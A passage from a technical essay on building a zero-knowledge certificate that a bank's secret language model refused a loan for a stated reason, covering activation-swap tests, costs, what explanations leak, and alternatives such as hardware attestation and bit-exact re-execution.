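Suppose the bank replaces its small network with a secret large language model that reads an application and answers "approve" or "refuse". A refused applicant would want a single certificate showing that this model refused her, that the stated reason describes how it decides, and that the description is rarely wrong. Most of the parts exist separately. Combining them requires that every proof refer to the same commitment and that the bank finalize its explanation before anyone chooses the tests.

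### From the commitment to the verdict

Let the reason be "too little of your income is left after debts". The formula behind it is that the model computes an internal quantity v, equal to income minus debts in thousands, and approves if v is at least 10. The bank also has to specify where v is, for example as a weighted sum of the activations halfway up the network. The certificate could then take five steps:

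1. The bank publishes a commitment c to its weights W.
2. It publishes the formula, the weighted sum that gives v, and the sentence that a regulator has approved for this formula.
3. A public source of randomness picks 300 pairs of applications from a pool that the regulator has kept secret until then.
4. In each pair, one application is the base b and the other is the source s. The bank runs the model on b, gives v the value it takes for s, and proves the resulting decision.
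5. For the applicant's own form, the bank proves the refusal. It then raises v to 10, leaves everything else alone, and proves that the model now approves.

A pair passes the test in step 4 if

Commit(W, z) = c and top(F(W, b; v ← v(s))) = g(s),

where v(s) is the value of v in the model's run on s, and g(s) is the decision that the formula predicts for s. Suppose the model secretly takes off 10 for applicants from certain districts. If the base comes from such a district and the source has an income of 45 and debts of 30, the formula predicts approval because v is 15, but the model refuses. If a tenth of the bases come from these districts and a fifth of the sources have a v between 10 and 20, then 2% of pairs expose the penalty. The bank would pass all 300 tests with a probability of only about 0.2%.

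By the sampling bound given earlier, 300 passes show with 95% confidence that the formula fails on less than about 1% of pairs. The applicant's own case could still be an exception, so step 5 tests it separately. The regulator should also require the removal test described earlier.

### Which parts exist

| Part | State in December 2026 | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment that hides the weights | working code (FlashProve) | 400 billion parameters |
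| Proved forward pass with hidden weights | working code, up to 1,024 tokens (FlashProve) | 400 billion |
| Committed activations | prototype that proves random samples of a run (FlashProve-Next) | 0.6 billion in the fullest test |
| Proved pass with overwritten activations | only on paper | none |
| Proof that an explanation method ran correctly | working code for LIME (ExpProof) | about 700 parameters |
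| Formal description of an internal mechanism | partial descriptions of open models, with an unexplained remainder | billions |
| Tests from public randomness | protocols exist, with no known use for explanations of secret language models | any |
| Error bound for every input in a region | working code, not yet zero-knowledge (PANDA) | 2.9 million |
| All parts together | no known system | none |

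Overwriting v would add very little arithmetic. If v is the weighted sum u·a of a row of activations a, and the weights u have length 1, the bank replaces a with

a + (v(s) − v(b)) × u.

The weighted sum of the new row is v(s), and the part of the row at right angles to u stays the same. Computing a new row of 5,120 numbers takes about 15,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to a forward pass. But FlashProve's circuit covers a single uninterrupted run from the prompt to the next token. Somebody would have to modify it so that one proof covers both runs and the swap between them, then extend the Lean proofs to the new protocol.

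As of December 2026, no published system seems to combine these parts for a language model. Song's survey covers full proofs, sampled proofs, re-execution and trusted hardware, and lists nothing that certifies explanations. A recent system could easily have escaped notice, since new ones appear almost every month. ExpProof comes closest, because its single relation covers the commitment, the forward passes, the choice of samples and the explanation, but it handles only tiny models and proves no error bound. For larger models, *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) proves in zero knowledge that the weights of a hidden add-on to an open language model have a particular structure, but it doesn't explain any output.

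### Time, storage and money

Nobody has published a cost for a combined certificate. The figures below are rough estimates based on Help Net Security's reported measurements for FlashProve: 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, 18.78 megabytes per proof and 17 seconds to check each proof. They apply if every test takes one pass of 1,024 tokens and the proofs stay separate.

| Tests | Failure rate ruled out (95% confidence) | Proving time | Size of proofs | Checking time |
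|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 s | 19 MB | 17 s |
| 300 | about 1% | 47 min | 5.6 GB | 85 min |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 7.8 h | 56 GB | 14 h |

The swaps add to this. If v is halfway up the network, each test takes a full pass for the base and half a pass for the source, so 300 tests take about 70 minutes. The nine seconds is an average over a batch of 24 requests, so a customer would wait nearly four minutes for even one proof.

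Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents, which implies a GPU price of about $2.50 an hour. At twice that price, 47 minutes on an H100 would cost less than $4. That is acceptable for a mortgage decision but far too much for a chatbot reply, since the tests take over 20,000 times as much GPU time as the decision they explain.

The total depends mainly on whether the explanation covers the whole model or a single decision. The formula for v applies to every applicant, so the bank can run the 300 tests once for each version of the model. Each decision then needs only the two passes in step 5. For 10,000 decisions a day, those passes would take about 52 hours of GPU time, enough to need three GPUs. A LIME explanation describes how the model behaves near one application, so each decision needs its own tests, and the same bank would need more than 320 GPUs.

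Few applicants would download 5.6 gigabytes. A consumer group could check a shared certificate once and publish the result, but applicants would then have to trust the group or repeat the check. The bank could instead use recursion to prove that a verifier has accepted all 300 proofs, and send only that proof. Solberg is working towards this for Sable but has built only the component that handles the hash function. According to noze, Attestable's proofs are smaller and quicker to check, at 4.35 to 7.92 megabytes and 157 to 648 milliseconds each. At those rates, checking 300 would take at most about three minutes, but Attestable has not named its proof system.

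Length is a harder limit, because an application form may fit into 1,024 tokens but a year of bank statements will not. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens, but 300 tests of that length would take it about 33 hours. Its proofs also leak the weights, as described earlier, which would limit a secret model to fewer than 70 certificates of 300 proofs each. With FlashProve, the bank could issue about 53,000 certificates before it had to make a new commitment.

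### What the explanation gives away

A zero-knowledge proof hides only the witness. The explanation is part of the public statement, so a good explanation can reveal the model even if the proof doesn't. A complete and accurate explanation of the bank's earlier network would state its whole formula, including the penalty and the threshold, so a competitor could copy the network from the letter to the applicant.

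Exact slopes can reveal weights directly. When the output of the unit max(0, 2 × x1 − x2) from the section on bounds is positive, raising x1 by 1 raises the output by 2, and raising x2 by 1 lowers it by 1. An explanation that gives these slopes therefore reveals the unit's weights. LIME's weights are less exact, but the information they reveal accumulates over many explanations. With five weights in each explanation, 140 explanations contain as many numbers as a network with 700 parameters. This doesn't mean that anyone could reconstruct the network from them, but the bank would still have disclosed some information about it.

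A large language model is harder to copy this way, because a short formula reveals almost nothing about 400 billion weights. The formula may still reveal the lending rule, which is probably what the bank most wants to keep from competitors and from applicants who would game it. No proof system can remove this conflict, because a more faithful explanation reveals more about how the bank decides. Anyone with a formula that predicts 99% of the bank's decisions can use it for free in place of the model in those cases.

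The bank could reduce the leak by committing to the formula instead of publishing it. It would then prove that the formula has at most, say, five terms, does not use the applicant's district, and passes the 300 tests. The applicant would learn these properties but not the formula. A court or supervisory authority could order the bank to open the commitment, which fits the procedure the Court of Justice set out for trade secrets.

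The bank should also have to publish failed tests, because otherwise it could keep drawing new tests until it passed. Publishing them leaks more information about the model, but the leak seems acceptably small. For someone who already has the formula, 300 pass-or-fail results reveal at most 300 bits about the model.

### Other ways to check the same claim

If the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the tests directly. FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times implies that 300 tests would take 30 to 40 seconds of GPU time without proofs. The customer still needs evidence that the provider serves the public model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs little computation. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt, then compares the model's scores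 for them with stored values. Ordinary rounding changed the scores by at most about 11 on the paper's measure, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. A variant with added noise ran about 15 times faster than the best earlier zero-knowledge system on Llama-2-7B, but that comparison predates FlashProve. The check requires a trusted party to compute the stored values, and if the prompt has 100 ordinary tokens, a provider that skips one token at random escapes detection 97% of the time.

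A trusted auditor can keep the weights secret and look for problems that nobody thought to write into a formula. But Dahlem and Vieira point out that an audit under a non-disclosure agreement moves the trust to the auditor instead of removing it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to reduce that trust for agreements between rival states. The owner of the computers hands over only signed hashes of its records. The verifier later picks some at random, and the owner enters the matching records into an isolated machine that outputs only what both sides have agreed to disclose. Cankaya expects such a system to be accepted only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The plan includes zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they become practical enough.

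Hardware attestation replaces the auditor with a security chip. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which the chip measures each stage of a server's start-up and reports a hash of the result. A separate server releases the decryption keys only if the hash matches approved software. Anthropic wants to use this to protect weights and user data, but the same method could show that a server had run an approved testing program on the bank's model. The program could include any explanation method, including one that uses swaps and floating-point arithmetic, because nobody has to turn the program into equations. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which protected mode lowered throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

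The customer then has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and whoever guards the building. Not all AI chips fully support attestation, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it would rely on its computing providers for physical security in the meantime. Attestation may satisfy a loan applicant, but Cankaya considers it unsuitable for rival governments, which are unlikely to trust each other's supply chains.

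A verifier who has the weights can also re-run the computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that floating-point results are usually repeatable down to the last bit if the verifier knows the type of GPU, the software versions, how the work was split between GPUs, and how many requests ran together. The first three rarely change, so the provider only has to record one extra integer per forward pass, the number of requests. The exceptions to this repeatability were some programs for integer-quantised models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a full forward pass of a model with 4 billion parameters. Exact repetition helps in checking explanations because it rules out rounding differences as the cause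 when a decision changes after a swap.

Some cryptographic checks need less computation because they commit to a run and examine only parts of it. The random openings that Anchuri and colleagues propose rely on repeated queries to catch a cheat eventually. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the provider commits to the model's internal states, and verifiers rerun the computation at unpredictable positions. It uses zero-knowledge proofs only when a dispute needs a final ruling. Song also describes a system that proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter model in 1,259 seconds, without hiding the weights. Like FlashProve-Next, all of these could miss the few steps an explanation depends on, so a bank that wants to save work should prove a sample of the tests, each in full.

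| Method | What the customer has to trust | Reported overhead | Weights stay secret from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | cryptographic assumptions and the verifier program | 70 to 95 times ordinary GPU time | yes |
| Open weights | that the provider serves the public model | one ordinary run per test | no |
| Auditor with access | the auditor | no general figure | no, the auditor sees them |
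| Hardware attestation | chip maker, firmware and physical security | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput | yes |
| Bit-exact re-execution | whoever repeats the run | one integer per pass, plus a full repeat | no |
| Random openings of a run | statistical properties of networks, and repeated checks | milliseconds per proof | only in part |
| Hidden test tokens | whoever computed the stored values, and the encryption | about 15 times faster than earlier zero-knowledge proofs | no |

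### When zero knowledge is worth its price

If the weights are open, a zero-knowledge proof has no secret to protect. If the applicant trusts a regulator that can inspect the model, a signed audit is cheaper and more thorough. A proof is worthwhile when the weights must stay secret and the two sides cannot agree on an auditor or chip maker to trust. It also helps when the evidence must last for years.

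The bank needs much less computation if it proves only disputed decisions. It publishes its commitment in advance and keeps each application and decision. Because integer arithmetic is exact, the bank can recompute the activations later. If one in a thousand of its 10,000 daily decisions led to a complaint, ten separate certificates of 300 tests each would take less than eight hours in total on one GPU. A bank that used floating-point arithmetic would have to record its runs as they happened. In Song's tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, such recording lowered throughput by 1% to 13%.

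The bank could also have people search for the explanation, as in the private audit described earlier. The auditor would write down the formula for v and run far more than 300 tests, without proofs, before signing the commitment. Each decision would then need only an ordinary proof of inference, which takes nine seconds. According to Infobae, two of the uses that Anthropic proposes for FlashProve are similar: showing that a safety analysis concerned a particular model, and supporting regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models. The applicant would have to trust the auditor about the formula, but would not have to trust the bank about which model it ran. For large language models, this is the only version of the combined certificate that a bank could come close to building with the tools of December 2026.
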